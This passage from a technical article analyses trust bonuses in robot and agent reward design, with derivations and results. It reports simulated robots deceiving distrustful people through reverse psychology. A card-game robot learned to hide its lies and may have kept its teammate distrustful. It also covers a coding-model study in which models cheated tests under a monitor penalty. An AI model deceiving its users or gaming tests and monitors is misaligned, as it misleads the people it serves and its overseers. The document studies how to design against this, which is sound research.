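A robot could also find out which model of the person is right by watching what they do. The simulated robot learns only whether its own recommendations were correct, and never updates its assumption about the person. Suppose the robot advises going in without gear, the person's trust is 0.3, and the intelligence report gives a 20% chance of a threat. A reverse-psychology person wears the gear 70% of the time and a disuse person only 14% of the time, so a few such choices would usually show which model is right.

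Guo and colleagues were unsatisfied with their 2021 design. In 2023 they wrote that it "remains unclear how to design such terms" and proposed a different bonus with a limit on the performance loss.

### A robot that learned to hide its lies

*ToP-ToM*, the card-game simulation, tried a bonus that depends on the level of trust instead of the time left. In the game, called Cheat, a player puts cards face down and claims that they are all of a certain rank, such as sevens. An opponent can accuse the player of cheating, which reveals the cards. The robot advises one player, its teammate, on whether to accuse the other. It knows whether the other player is cheating, but its teammate doesn't know that it knows.

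The basic reward counts cards. It goes up when the teammate's hand shrinks and when the opponent's hand grows. The trust-aware version is

R = −αΔC₁ + βΔC₂ + μδT, with δ = ⌈0.5 − T⌉.

Here ΔC₁ and ΔC₂ are the changes in the number of cards that the teammate and the opponent hold, and α, β and μ are positive weights. T is the robot's estimate of its teammate's trust, based on its past successes and failures. The brackets mean rounding up, so δ is 1 when trust is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. (A sentence beneath the formula describes the switch the other way round, but the paper's discussion of its results agrees with the formula.)

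The researchers recorded 8,000 games in which the robot gave random advice to simulated players. They then trained three robots on these recordings: one with the card reward alone, one with a reward for trust always added, and one with that reward added only when trust was low. The table shows how often the teammate judged the opponent correctly after hearing the robot's advice, and how many times the robot successfully used reverse psychology on a distrustful teammate.

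| Robot's reward | Accuracy, low trust | Accuracy, high trust | Accuracy, overall | Reverse psychology, opponent cheating | Reverse psychology, opponent honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random advice) | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.61 | n/a | n/a |
| Cards only | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 3,484 | 454 |
| Cards, plus trust always | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Cards, plus trust when low | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 192 | 1,468 |

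The switched bonus cut the total number of successful reversals from 3,938 to 1,660, but it increased the number that stayed hidden. When the opponent is cheating, the robot says not to accuse them, the distrustful teammate accuses them anyway, and the cards show that the robot was wrong. When the opponent is honest, the robot says to accuse them, the teammate refuses, and the cards stay face down. Only the first kind of lie can damage trust, because the second is never revealed. Hidden reversals made up 12% of the successful ones with the card reward alone and 88% with the switched bonus.

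*ToP-ToM* presents this as a good balance because the robot keeps the benefits of reverse psychology without the risk to trust. Anyone who objects to the manipulation itself should find it worrying. The bonus rewarded trust, which a robot can protect by being honest or by not getting caught. The reconnaissance robot could not avoid getting caught, since the team sees what each site contains after searching it. Most real advice is more like the card game, because people seldom learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

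The switch also gives a robot maximising this reward some reason to keep its teammate slightly distrustful, because the trust term is worth almost half of μ per decision just below a trust of 0.5 and nothing just above it. The published results do not include trust levels, but the accuracy figures offer some indirect evidence that this happened. If the overall accuracy is an average over all decisions, the robot with the switched bonus made about 30% of its decisions at low trust, compared with 10% to 15% for the robot that always valued trust.

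Accuracy at low trust fell to 0.42, which is worse than random advice, probably because honest advice backfires with a teammate inclined to do the opposite.

### Has anyone tried it on people?

Everything above comes from simulations in which the researchers also wrote the rules for how the person behaves. As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested the same robot on real people both with and without a decaying trust bonus.

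One study used such a bonus with people. In the mission with 45 participants and 100 houses, Bhat and colleagues rewarded the drone for gaining trust, with a weight that shrank to zero by the last house. Every participant worked with this version of the drone, so the study cannot show what the bonus changed.

The Michigan group then dropped the bonus. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) argued in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* that the bounded rationality disuse model made it unnecessary, because a robot that shares a person's priorities gains nothing by misleading someone who chooses sensibly for themselves. The reasoning is sound for this model, but the 12-participant experiment did not include a robot with a bonus for comparison.

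The later experiments do show that a robot can gain trust without a reward for it. Bhat and colleagues found that trust at the end of the mission averaged 0.64 when the robot learned and adopted each person's priorities between safety and speed, compared with 0.33 when it assumed the person shared its own. Team performance did not differ significantly. However, Bhat and Shi found no gain in trust from adapting when the robot began with a good estimate of what people typically want.

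Other tasks also give a robot reason to build trust without a bonus, because the task reward already favours being trusted when distrust leads people to take over. In the table-clearing task of *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, the robot removed three plastic bottles before attempting a wine glass, because people with little trust would otherwise have stepped in to stop it. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studied a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves while a person supervised. The robot earned 3 points for a successful pick-up, 1 for asking for help and nothing if the supervisor interrupted, and it lost 4 for a failure. The reward did not include trust, but supervisors were mostly more likely to interrupt when their trust was low. In a test with people, a robot that planned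 with a model of trust outperformed one that ignored trust.

The closest thing to a controlled test of a trust term is a driving study by Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*. Thirty people sat at a steering wheel and pedals while a simulated autonomous car tried to merge into their lane. The car's planner weighed a trust term, which favoured predictable, accommodating driving, against an influence term, which favoured keeping the driver unsure of what the car would do, since uncertain drivers tend to give way. Each participant faced 20 merge attempts from each of three versions of the planner. One used only the trust term, one used only the influence term, and one switched to influence when it had been failing to merge or when the driver had come to expect it to yield.

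On a scale from 1 to 7, the median rating for trusting the car to behave safely was 5 for the trust-only version, 3 for the switching version and 2 for the influence-only version. The balance between the terms therefore affected real people's trust, and it also affected the task. Drivers learned that the trust-only car would yield and increasingly refused to let it in, while the switching car performed about as well as the influence-only one.

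The simulated person in the reconnaissance study could not respond in this way, because they share the robot's goal and have nothing to gain from its predictability. The driving study shows that a reward for trust can have greater downsides when interests conflict and people adapt. But it is only a rough guide to the 2021 bonus, because Mun and colleagues treated safe, successful driving as a fixed constraint and traded trust against influence within it, and none of the 30 drivers encountered a car that planned for the task alone.

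## Can a bonus stop manipulation if it leaves the best policy unchanged?

The 2021 trust bonus made the robot lie less, but it also lowered the task reward, by 65 points per mission in the worst simulated case. The kind of bonus that Ng and colleagues found avoids this loss because it leaves the best policy unchanged, so a robot will still lie if lying is best for the task. Guo and colleagues built their 2023 trust bonus from the same formula, but it does change the robot's behaviour. The guarantee that the best policy stays the same is for tasks that go on indefinitely, and their missions end after a fixed number of sites.

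### A bonus that cancels out

The formula starts with a *potential*, written Φ, which assigns a score to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The designer can choose the scores freely. For a robot that should build trust, Φ might be 100 times the person's trust.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a bonus leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were. To see why, add up the bonuses over three rounds, discounting each round as usual:

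[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + γ²[γΦ(s₄) − Φ(s₃)] = γ³Φ(s₄) − Φ(s₁).

The potentials of the states in between appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Over N rounds, the total is

γᴺΦ(s_end) − Φ(s₁),

where s_end is the state after the last round. If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γᴺΦ(s_end) shrinks to nothing as N grows. All that remains is −Φ(s₁). The agent cannot influence this term, because the starting state is fixed before it does anything. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, and whichever policy was best before the bonus is still best after it.

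As an example of the cancellation, suppose Φ is 100 times trust, γ is 0.9 and the person's trust is 0.5. If the robot lies and trust falls to 0.4, its bonus is 0.9 × 40 − 50 = −14. If it is honest and trust rises to 0.55, its bonus is 0.9 × 55 − 50 = −0.5, which is 13.5 points higher. The next bonus subtracts the potential of the state the robot has just reached, which is 40 after the lie and 55 after the honest advice. This gives the lie a 15-point advantage one round later, worth 13.5 points now, so the robot receives no net penalty for lying.

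The bonus shifts every policy's total reward by the same constant, so the differences between policies stay the same. Ng and colleagues therefore extended the result to near-optimal policies. A policy that scores 3 points below the best on the task also scores 3 points below the best on the combined reward. The cancellation also stops an agent from collecting extra reward by going in circles, which a simulated cyclist did with a cruder bonus.

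Ng and colleagues also showed the converse. Unless the designer knows more about the problem, any bonus on transitions between states that isn't based on a potential may change the best policy. A designer who wants a guarantee for every possible environment therefore has to use a potential.

### Why a harmless bonus cannot help

If every optimal policy for the task involves manipulation and a bonus preserves the optimal policies, an agent that optimises fully will still follow a manipulative policy. This applies to any policy-invariant bonus, whether or not it is based on potentials.

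The only exception is when an honest policy earns exactly as much task reward as the best manipulative one. The agent may then happen to choose the honest policy, with or without the bonus. An arbitrarily small reward for honesty would ensure that choice, but it would not be policy-invariant, because it would remove the manipulative policy from the optimal set.

A bonus that works must therefore make the agent give up some task reward. The smallest possible loss is the difference in task reward between the best policy overall and the best policy that does not manipulate. In the two-round example this difference was 0.014, and the bonus of 0.05 reduced task reward by exactly that amount. In the 2021 simulations, with a good scanner and a distrustful person who did the opposite of what the robot advised, a consistently honest robot scored about 110 points less per mission than one that was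 free to lie. No design can make the robot equally honest with a smaller loss, although a designer can settle for a robot that lies less often.

Letting the potential change over time does not remove this limitation. Bahrpeyma describes a later theorem by Devlin and Kudenko, which allows such changes as long as each bonus subtracts the old potential of the state the agent leaves and adds the new potential of the state it enters. The sum of the bonuses still telescopes, so the optimal policies stay the same.

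*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADOPS, a method that does not rely on potentials. The agent estimates its expected task reward and expected bonus separately. If the bonus would make an action look attractive even though it is worse for the task than the agent's current policy, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to prevent this. If the bonus would put the agent off an action that is at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises it. The optimal policies stay the same even though the total bonus can depend on what the agent does, which is impossible with standard potential-based methods. The proof assumes that training settles only on stable policies, which roughly means that the agent does not stay with a policy when changing one action in one state would clearly improve it.

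The extra freedom is useful for exploration. Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents need a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. All the versions of ADOPS did better than the plain exploration bonus, while earlier methods that preserve the optimal policies did worse. But if a robot lies because lying is best for the task, ADOPS would stop a bonus for honesty from correcting it. Wherever the bonus was large enough to make the robot tell the truth, ADOPS would reduce it, because honest advice is worse for the task, until the robot did better by lying again.

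### Agents that are still learning

The argument so far applies to an agent that has found its best policy. Many agents never find it, and a policy-invariant bonus can affect what they try while learning.

Wiewiora worked out what this effect amounts to for Q-learning, a common algorithm that keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total future reward from each action in each state. After each step the learner compares its old estimate with the reward it just received plus γ times its best estimate for the next state, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum. A learner with a potential-based bonus corrects its estimate by a fraction of

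r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′) − Q(s, a).

Now take a learner that gets no bonus but starts with Φ(s) already added to every Q-value. Its correction is the same fraction of

r + γ[max Q(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

which is the same quantity with its terms in a different order. If the two learners have the same experiences, they make identical corrections at every step. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), and since this difference is the same for every action in a state, both learners rank the actions in the same way. They also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as most learners do. The bonus is thus equivalent to a set of opening guesses.

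In the two-round example, a potential equal to the person's trust would give the robot initial estimates of 0.62 for the value of the state after honest advice and 0.32 for the state after a lie. The robot would then value honesty in round one at 0.52 + 0.9 × 0.62 = 1.078 and lying at 0.48 + 0.9 × 0.32 = 0.768, so it would start out honest. But the estimate for the low-trust state is too low, because a robot that lies again there earns 0.68 on average. Once the robot has experimented enough to learn this, its estimate for lying in round one rises to 1.092, and it switches to lying.

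A bonus of this kind could therefore keep a learner honest for a while, or even permanently if it stops exploring too early. It is a poor safeguard, because it works only until the agent learns something that more training would teach it. How long that takes also depends on details unrelated to honesty. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained a Q-learner to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state as the potential, which is the most informative choice. When all the Q-values started at 0, the learner soon found a good route. When they started at 1 or at −1, it had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. They also showed that adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones can speed up learning, even though this adds no new preference between those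 states.

Some learners get no push from the bonuses, even temporarily. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, making an action more likely if high rewards tend to follow it. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that potential-based shaping leaves the average adjustment unchanged for a standard method of this kind. From any point onward, the bonuses add up to a number that depends on the current state but not on the action taken there, so on average they don't favour any action. But they can make the adjustments noisier.

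Wiewiora's result is even less useful for the reconnaissance robot. The robot calculates its best policy by working backwards from the final site, so it has no initial estimates for a bonus to improve. To stop manipulation, its bonus has to change which policy is best.

### What remains when a mission ends

With a limited number of rounds, the sum of the bonuses keeps its final term, γᴺΦ(s_end). The agent's actions influence which state it ends in, so this term can change the best policy.

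Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, illustrated the problem with an agent that chooses between two final states. The first is worth 100 points on the task and has a potential of 10, while the second is worth nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With the bonus, the agent compares 100 + 10γ with 1,000γ and picks the second state whenever γ is above about 0.1. The problem is common because, as *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out, practical learning algorithms have to cut off their runs. Grześ proposed setting the potential to zero in whatever state a run ends, which removes the final term and restores the original guarantee.

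Removing the final term would not help a designer who wants to prevent manipulation, because it is the only part of the bonus that can change the best policy. Guo and colleagues kept it. If the potential rises with trust, the robot's total bonus is a reward for the trust that remains at the end of the mission, minus a constant that the robot cannot affect. This bonus makes the robot give up some task reward, and Guo and colleagues showed how to limit that loss.

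They assumed that the person responds to trust and advice according to a fixed rule, so the robot faces an ordinary planning problem. Write V(π) for the task reward that a policy π earns on average, and V′(π) for its task reward plus bonuses. The telescoping sum gives

V′(π) = V(π) + γᴺE_π[Φ(s_end)] − Φ(s₁),

where E_π is the average when the robot follows π. Let π* be the best policy for the task and π′ the best policy for the combined reward. By definition, V′(π′) is at least as large as V′(π*). Writing out both sides, cancelling Φ(s₁) and rearranging leads to

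V(π*) − V(π′) ≤ γᴺ(E_π′[Φ(s_end)] − E_π*[Φ(s_end)]).

The left side is the performance loss, and the right side is the extra bonus the robot receives for leaving the person in a better final state. The robot therefore never gives up more task reward than it gains in bonus. A designer can keep the loss to at most ε by keeping the difference between the two average final potentials to at most γ⁻ᴺε.

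Checking this directly would require knowing both policies in advance. Guo and colleagues therefore used a stricter condition that is easier to verify. It requires that the highest final potential the robot could reach exceed the lowest by no more than γ⁻ᴺε.

### Turning a loss limit into a bonus

The trust model makes the possible final states easy to list. As before, each correct recommendation adds a fixed amount, w_s, to α, and each wrong one adds w_f to β. If the robot is right k times in N rounds, the totals end at

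α₁ + w_s·k and β₁ + w_f·(N − k).

So for a given starting point there are only N + 1 possible endings, one for each number of correct recommendations. Guo and colleagues chose a linear potential, Φ = aα + bβ, and looked for the values of a and b that reward honesty most strongly within the loss limit. Replacing a wrong recommendation with a correct one changes the final potential by a·w_s − b·w_f. Over all N rounds, the potential can therefore vary by N times this amount, and the design problem becomes a small linear program, meaning that both the goal and the limits are linear in a and b:

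maximise a·w_s − b·w_f, subject to −γ⁻ᴺε/N ≤ a·w_s − b·w_f ≤ γ⁻ᴺε/N.

The solution is to make a·w_s − b·w_f equal to its upper limit. Many pairs of a and b do this. Guo and colleagues set b to zero, which gives

Φ = γ⁻ᴺεα/(N·w_s).

The choice of b doesn't affect the robot's decisions, because it changes the total bonus by an amount that depends only on the starting state and the length of the mission.

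Substituting this potential into the telescoping sum shows what the robot is really paid for. Each correct recommendation raises the final α by w_s, so it raises the discounted total by

γᴺ · γ⁻ᴺε/(N·w_s) · w_s = ε/N.

The construction is therefore equivalent to a fixed bonus of ε/N for each correct recommendation, measured in points at the start of the mission. Apart from the constant, the total bonus ranges from zero for a robot that is always wrong to ε for one that is always right.

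The robot discounts points from later sites when it plans, so the payment must grow from site to site to stay worth ε/N in the plan. At site n, the payment is ε/(N·γⁿ⁻¹) points. The 2021 bonus, by contrast, had a weight that shrank as the mission went on. The table gives the payment for a mission with 15 sites and a discount factor of 0.9. It also shows how much trust a reverse-psychology person needs before honest advice scores higher than dishonest advice at a site with a 6% chance of a threat, ignoring the advice's effect on task rewards at later sites.

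| Site | Payment, ε = 30 | Honesty wins above a trust of | Payment, ε = 300 | Honesty wins above a trust of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.48 | 20 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.47 | 30 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 0.44 | 52 | 0 |
| 15 | 8.7 | 0.40 | 87 | 0 |

The robot with the 2021 bonus went back to lying near the end of a mission, when its bonus had almost disappeared. With the 2023 bonus and a high enough ε, the robot has the strongest reason to be honest at the last sites. With an ε of 30, though, it would still lie at a site like this to anyone whose trust was below 0.4.

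The derivation also shows that the robot usually gives up less than ε. It earns ε/N for each additional correct recommendation, so it will give up at most that much task reward for each one. In the 2021 simulations with a distrustful reverse-psychology person and a good scanner, the robot was right at about 4 of the 15 sites when it was free to lie and about 11 when it was honest. The seven extra correct recommendations would earn it 7ε/15, slightly less than half of ε. To make honesty worthwhile with such a person, the designer would have to set the limit ε at more than twice the task reward the robot loses by being honest.

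Guo and colleagues presented their method as an alternative to computing the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot gain more trust without losing task reward. They considered the front computationally demanding and noted that someone with expertise would still have to choose a point on it. But if trust is measured by the number of correct recommendations, a robot that maximises task reward plus a fixed bonus per correct recommendation follows a policy on the front. Choosing ε therefore selects a point on the front and still requires expert judgement. The advantage is that the designer can express that judgement as a limit on lost points.

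### Limits of 0, 30 and 300

Guo and colleagues tested the bonus in a simulated search mission like the one from 2021. They used the same scores, a discount factor of 0.9 and a person who follows the reverse-psychology model, and computed the robot's best advice at the first site for many starting values of α and β. The robot's scan showed a 6% chance of a threat there, so the honest advice was to go in without the gear.

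With no bonus (ε at 0), the robot's advice flipped close to the line where α equals β, as in the earlier study. With ε at 30, honest advice was best for a larger range of starting points, including some where the person was mildly distrustful. With ε at 300, honest advice was best for most starting points. When ε was large, higher initial trust also led to higher task rewards, which makes sense because a consistently honest robot does better with someone who listens to it.

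In each case the robot gave up no more than ε in task reward, as the theorem requires. But an ε of 300 is too large to rule out any policy. If danger levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the simulation assumes, the better choice about the gear beats the worse one by about 23 points per site on average. Even in an endless mission, with a discount factor of 0.9, a team that always chose correctly would average only about 230 points more than one that always chose wrongly. No advice could therefore reduce the team's average reward by 300 points.

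The setting of 30 is more informative about the trade-off because it does restrict the robot. Under it, the robot became honest with more people but still misled many of those with low trust. For moderate limits, the results support the conclusion that the robot needs a more distrustful partner before it starts to lie. This is weaker than Guo and colleagues' conclusion that their method overcomes the manipulative behaviour of a robot driven purely by performance.

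The theorem limits only the loss on the task, so a designer who sets a low ε has no guarantee of how honest the robot will be. If the best honest policy does worse on the task than the best policy by more than ε, the bonus cannot make the robot fully honest without exceeding that limit.

### Does the bonus make distrust more valuable?

Guo and colleagues found that when ε was 300, the total of task reward and bonuses was higher for missions that began with low trust than for those that began with high trust. They suggested that the robot has more potential to earn the bonus when there is more trust to gain. If so, the bonus might give a robot a reason to keep people distrustful, as the switched bonus in the card game may have done.

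The telescoping sum points to a more harmless explanation. With the potential that Guo and colleagues used, the bonuses in a mission add up to

(ε/N)·k − (1 − γᴺ)·γ⁻ᴺεα₁/(N·w_s).

The first term rewards the robot for correct recommendations. It can make up to N of them and receive up to ε regardless of the person's initial trust, so low initial trust does not increase the bonus available from this term.

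The other term is a deduction that grows with α₁, the person's good experiences before the mission. It comes mainly from the constant −Φ(s₁) in the telescoping sum. With 15 sites and a w_s of 10, as in the 2021 mission, and an ε of 300, the deduction is about 7.7 points for each unit of α₁. A mission that starts with an α₁ of 100 scores about 386 points lower than one that starts at 50, before anyone has entered a building. The task rewards could not differ by nearly that much, so the deduction alone is enough to produce the pattern.

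The deduction gives the robot no reason to lower anyone's trust, because it depends on the starting state, which the robot cannot change once the mission begins. If the robot reaches a low-potential state partway through, its later deductions are smaller, but it has already missed the bonus for reaching a higher-potential one, and the two effects cancel. Also, α never falls in this trust model. A wrong recommendation lowers trust by raising β, which the chosen potential leaves out.

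The constant would matter only if someone used the combined reward to compare missions. For example, a dispatcher that assigned robots to the partners with the highest expected combined reward would favour people with few good experiences of robots. Comparing missions by task reward alone avoids this, and is how shaping is meant to be judged.

### Where the guarantee is weak

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they proved only a sufficient condition. A bonus that satisfies it keeps the loss within ε, but a bonus that violates it may also keep it there. For example, when a person trusts the robot completely and will continue to, honest advice is already the best policy for the task. A large bonus for honesty would then cause no loss, but it would still violate the condition, which depends on the potentials of all possible endings and not on whether the robot has any reason to choose between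 them. With a necessary condition, designers would know how much stronger they could make the bonus.

Guo and colleagues also tried only linear potentials, which give the same bonus for each correct recommendation regardless of how much the person already trusts the robot. The theorem allows other shapes, such as a potential that rises steeply around a trust of 0.5, which would concentrate the bonus where the robot's advice tends to flip. They also describe, but did not simulate, a bonus for moving trust towards a chosen target, which could discourage the robot from making people trust it too much.

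Discounting weakens the guarantee because the limit ε applies to losses discounted to the start of the mission. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point lost at the final site of a 15-site mission counts as only 0.23 points. In a 100-site mission, it counts for almost nothing, and the bonus for a correct recommendation at the last site would be about 10,000 points with an ε of 30. No choice about the gear at a single site is worth more than 49 points, so the task reward would have practically no influence on the robot's advice by then, even though the discounted loss would still be within the limit.

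The bonus's effect also depends on how far ahead the robot plans. If the same team goes on a second 15-site mission and the robot plans for both together with the same potential, the deduction at the start of the second mission cancels the reward for trust at the end of the first. Only the reward at the end of the second mission remains, and after 15 more rounds of discounting, each correct recommendation is worth about a fifth of what the designer intended. The designer can restore that value by recalculating the potential for 30 sites. But if the robot plans for a working relationship with no fixed end, the conditions of the 1999 theorem hold again, and a bounded potential gives the robot no reason to stop lying.

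## How are the weight and its decay chosen?

Guo and colleagues derived the size of their 2023 bonus from a limit on lost points, and that bonus grows from site to site. They picked the weight of the 2021 bonus by hand and made it shrink. The agent still gains from lying if the weight is too small, and neglects the task if it is too large. The speed of the decay matters at least as much as the starting size.

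### The smallest weight that works

When a site has a 6% chance of a threat and a reverse-psychology person's trust is 0.3, the weight must exceed about 17.5 points for honest advice to earn the agent more reward than lying. Without the bonus, lying earns 15.4 points more than honesty. Honesty earns 0.88 more bonuses on average, so the threshold is 15.4 divided by 0.88.

The break-even weight changes little with the danger of the site. When the scan is less certain, a lie gains less, but honest advice has less of an advantage in earning the bonus, and the two effects nearly cancel. At a trust of 0.3, the break-even weight is 17.6 points if the scan rules out a threat, 16.9 if the chance of a threat is 20%, and 19.6 if a threat is certain. It rises steeply only near an even chance, because honest and false advice then earn the bonus about equally often. Trust has a much larger effect. At the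 6% site, the break-even weight is about 9 points for a trust of 0.4 and about 44 for a trust of zero.

The weight that Guo and colleagues used at site k was

λ(k) = 80/(1 + e^(0.5k)).

The table compares it with the trust a person needs before honest advice wins at a 6% site. The last two columns are for a person whose trust starts at 0.33, as it does in half of the simulated missions.

| Site | Weight | Honesty wins above a trust of | Trust if all earlier advice was right | Trust if only the first advice was wrong |
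|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 9.5 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The weight exceeds 17.5 at only the first two sites. If every recommendation is right, trust stays above the rising threshold and reaches neutral at site 6. If the first recommendation is wrong, trust is below the threshold by site 4, and the robot has a reason to lie again. With danger levels spread evenly between 0 and 1, even honest advice is wrong about a quarter of the time, so many missions will start with a wrong recommendation.

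These thresholds don't account for future rounds. The full planner includes them, and they can shift its advice either way, because higher trust makes later bonuses easier to earn while lower trust makes later lies more profitable. The table is therefore only a rough guide to what the simulated robot did.

Guo and colleagues give no rule for choosing the weight's scale of 80 or its decay rate of 0.5. Doubling the scale would keep the weight above 17.5 for four sites instead of two, while halving the decay rate would keep it above 17.5 for five. Keeping it above 17.5 for all 15 sites by changing only the scale would take a value of more than 31,000, which would make the first bonus worth about 12,000 points. Lowering only the decay rate, to about 0.085, would have the same reach with a first bonus of just 38 points.

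A steep decline can still be justified. The 2021 weights total about 92 points over the mission, 66 of them at the first three sites. Spread evenly, the same total would give about 6 points per site, too little to change the robot's advice to anyone whose trust is below about 0.43. Concentrating the bonus at the start gives the robot a chance to build trust, and once trust is well above 0.5, honesty is usually best for the task anyway.

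### When the weight is too large

Similar arithmetic applies to language models. *hacktrace* (2026) describes training a model to write code with the reward R − λψ. R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails, and ψ is a monitor's score between 0 and 1 for how much the model seems to have cheated. A cheat that passes gets a reward of 1 − λψ, while an honest failure with a ψ of 0 gets 0. If λ is 0.5, cheating gets a higher reward than honest failure even when ψ is 1. If λ is 1, the two rewards are equal when ψ is 1, and if λ is 10, cheating gets a lower reward than honest failure once ψ exceeds 0.1.

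The results roughly fit this pattern. Weak penalties did not suppress cheating. With λ at 1 and longer training, cheating accounted for 0.0% of passing programs under one monitor and 50.9% under another. With λ at 10, the share was below 1% under both monitors. A larger weight can therefore make up for a monitor that gives low scores to real cheating.

The break-even calculation sets no upper limit on the weight, but too large a weight can keep the agent from learning its main objective. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a language model trained with several penalties at once, including ones for repetition and for echoing text. Positive rewards typically ranged from 0.1 to 0.8, and the combined penalties outweighed them. The model learned to copy familiar text, because anything more creative risked several penalties. The developers cut the largest possible total penalty from 2.8 to 0.85, and they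 recommend keeping this total below half of a typical positive reward. Their reduced total doesn't meet this recommendation, since it exceeds even the highest typical reward.

*RLVP* (2026) calls the extreme case an "inaction trap". When the developers trained a policy on a penalty with no reward for the outcome, it avoided the penalty but did not complete the task in any run. They recommend using the penalty only to influence how the agent reaches its goal, and pairing it with a credit for complying. Without the credit, learning was slower and less stable. The reconnaissance robot cannot fall into this trap because it has to recommend something at every site, but a robot that was allowed to stay silent might always do so if its designer penalised false advice instead of rewarding advice that proves right.

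A rule based on typical rewards also leaves out how much the agent gains by manipulating people, which is what matters most for manipulation. With a person whose trust is close to zero, the reconnaissance robot would need a weight of 44 to 50 points to stay honest at clear-cut sites. No decision about the gear is worth more than 49 points, so a bonus strong enough to keep the robot honest with everyone would count for about as much as the task.

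### Fading over a mission or over training

A weight can shrink over the course of a mission or over the course of training. Bahrpeyma separates the two by counting the agent's interactions with its environment separately from revisions to the bonus. The 2021 schedule lowers the weight as interactions accumulate. Its formula never changes, and the weight falls only because the site number rises.

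The difference matters in the two-round example, where the bonus for honesty is 0.05 in round one and zero in round two. The round-one bonus stays in the robot's objective however long the robot trains, so the final policy is honest.

Suppose the designer starts the round-one bonus at 0.05 and reduces it linearly to zero over 1,000 training missions. Honesty earns more reward than lying only while the bonus exceeds the 0.014 that lying gains. After about mission 720, the robot is training on a reward that favours lying.

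Decaying the bonus over rounds leaves the last rounds unprotected against manipulation, and a robot that plans ahead takes this into account from the start. Decaying it over training eventually leaves every round unprotected, because the designer intends the bonus to have no effect on the final policy.

Whether a learner returns to lying after the bonus is gone depends on what it has learned. A Q-learner with accurate estimates of both options values lying at 1.092, while its estimate for honesty falls from 1.128 towards 1.078 as the bonus fades. It switches to lying as soon as the estimate for honesty is the lower of the two. A Q-learner that has explored too little may stay honest for longer. A policy-gradient learner that has almost stopped lying collects very little data about lies, so it could take a long time to change back. Decaying the bonus over training can therefore leave the agent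 honest, but only because it has not finished learning.

The choice of clock also affects potential-based bonuses. Between training missions, a designer can multiply such a bonus by any constant and keep its guarantee, because half of a potential is still a potential. Within a mission, as Bahrpeyma points out, multiplying the bonus by a changing weight w is not enough. Devlin and Kudenko's rule for changing potentials requires the form

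γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s),

with the new weight on the state that the agent enters. None of the scheduled methods in Bahrpeyma's comparison does this.

If the designer uses wₖ for both states, the potentials no longer cancel. The robot receives γwₖΦ(s′) on entering a state, but the next bonus subtracts only wₖ₊₁Φ(s′). After discounting, it keeps

γ(wₖ − wₖ₊₁)Φ(s′).

For example, let Φ be 100 times the person's trust and γ be 0.9, and suppose the weight falls from 1 to 0.5 after the first round. If honesty raises trust to 0.55 and a lie lowers it to 0.40, an honest robot keeps 0.9 × 0.5 × 15 = 6.75 points more than one that lies.

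This can change the best policy, which could be useful for preventing manipulation, though a designer who only wants faster learning would consider it a mistake. It rewards trust in the middle of a mission, so it would work even in a mission with no fixed end, where an ordinary potential-based bonus has no effect on the best policy. The reward for trust stops when the weight stops falling.

### Schedules that end with training

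Most research on fading bonuses aims to speed up learning, so the bonus is not meant to affect the final policy. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) wanted an agent to benefit from good advice without being permanently harmed by bad advice. They showed that an earlier method, which tried to turn any advice into a potential while the agent learned, could change the best policy, and that a corrected version slowed learning even when the advice was good.

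Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone and biases the agent's choice of action. The agent learns one estimate, Q, of the task reward that each action leads to. It learns another, A, of how much approval the action will earn from the adviser in the long run. It then picks the action with the highest value of

Q + ξA.

The weight ξ is 1 in the first episode and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. A larger C therefore lets the advice influence the agent for more episodes.

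Behboudian and colleagues tested PIES on a grid of four squares. A bad adviser rewarded moves away from the goal, and a good one rewarded moves towards it. They tried values of 5, 10, 20 and 50 for C. The best value was 50 with the good adviser and 5 with the bad one, whose advice therefore lost all influence after five episodes. These were the largest and smallest values they tried, so an even slower or faster decay might have done better. With good advice on two harder tasks, the best values were 100 for crossing a 20-by-20 grid and 200 for balancing a pole on a cart.

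The researchers chose each value by comparing complete learning curves, and they knew which adviser was good. A designer without that knowledge would have to guess the values. With PIES, though, a bad guess only delays learning, because the agent can still find the best policy for the task once ξ reaches zero.

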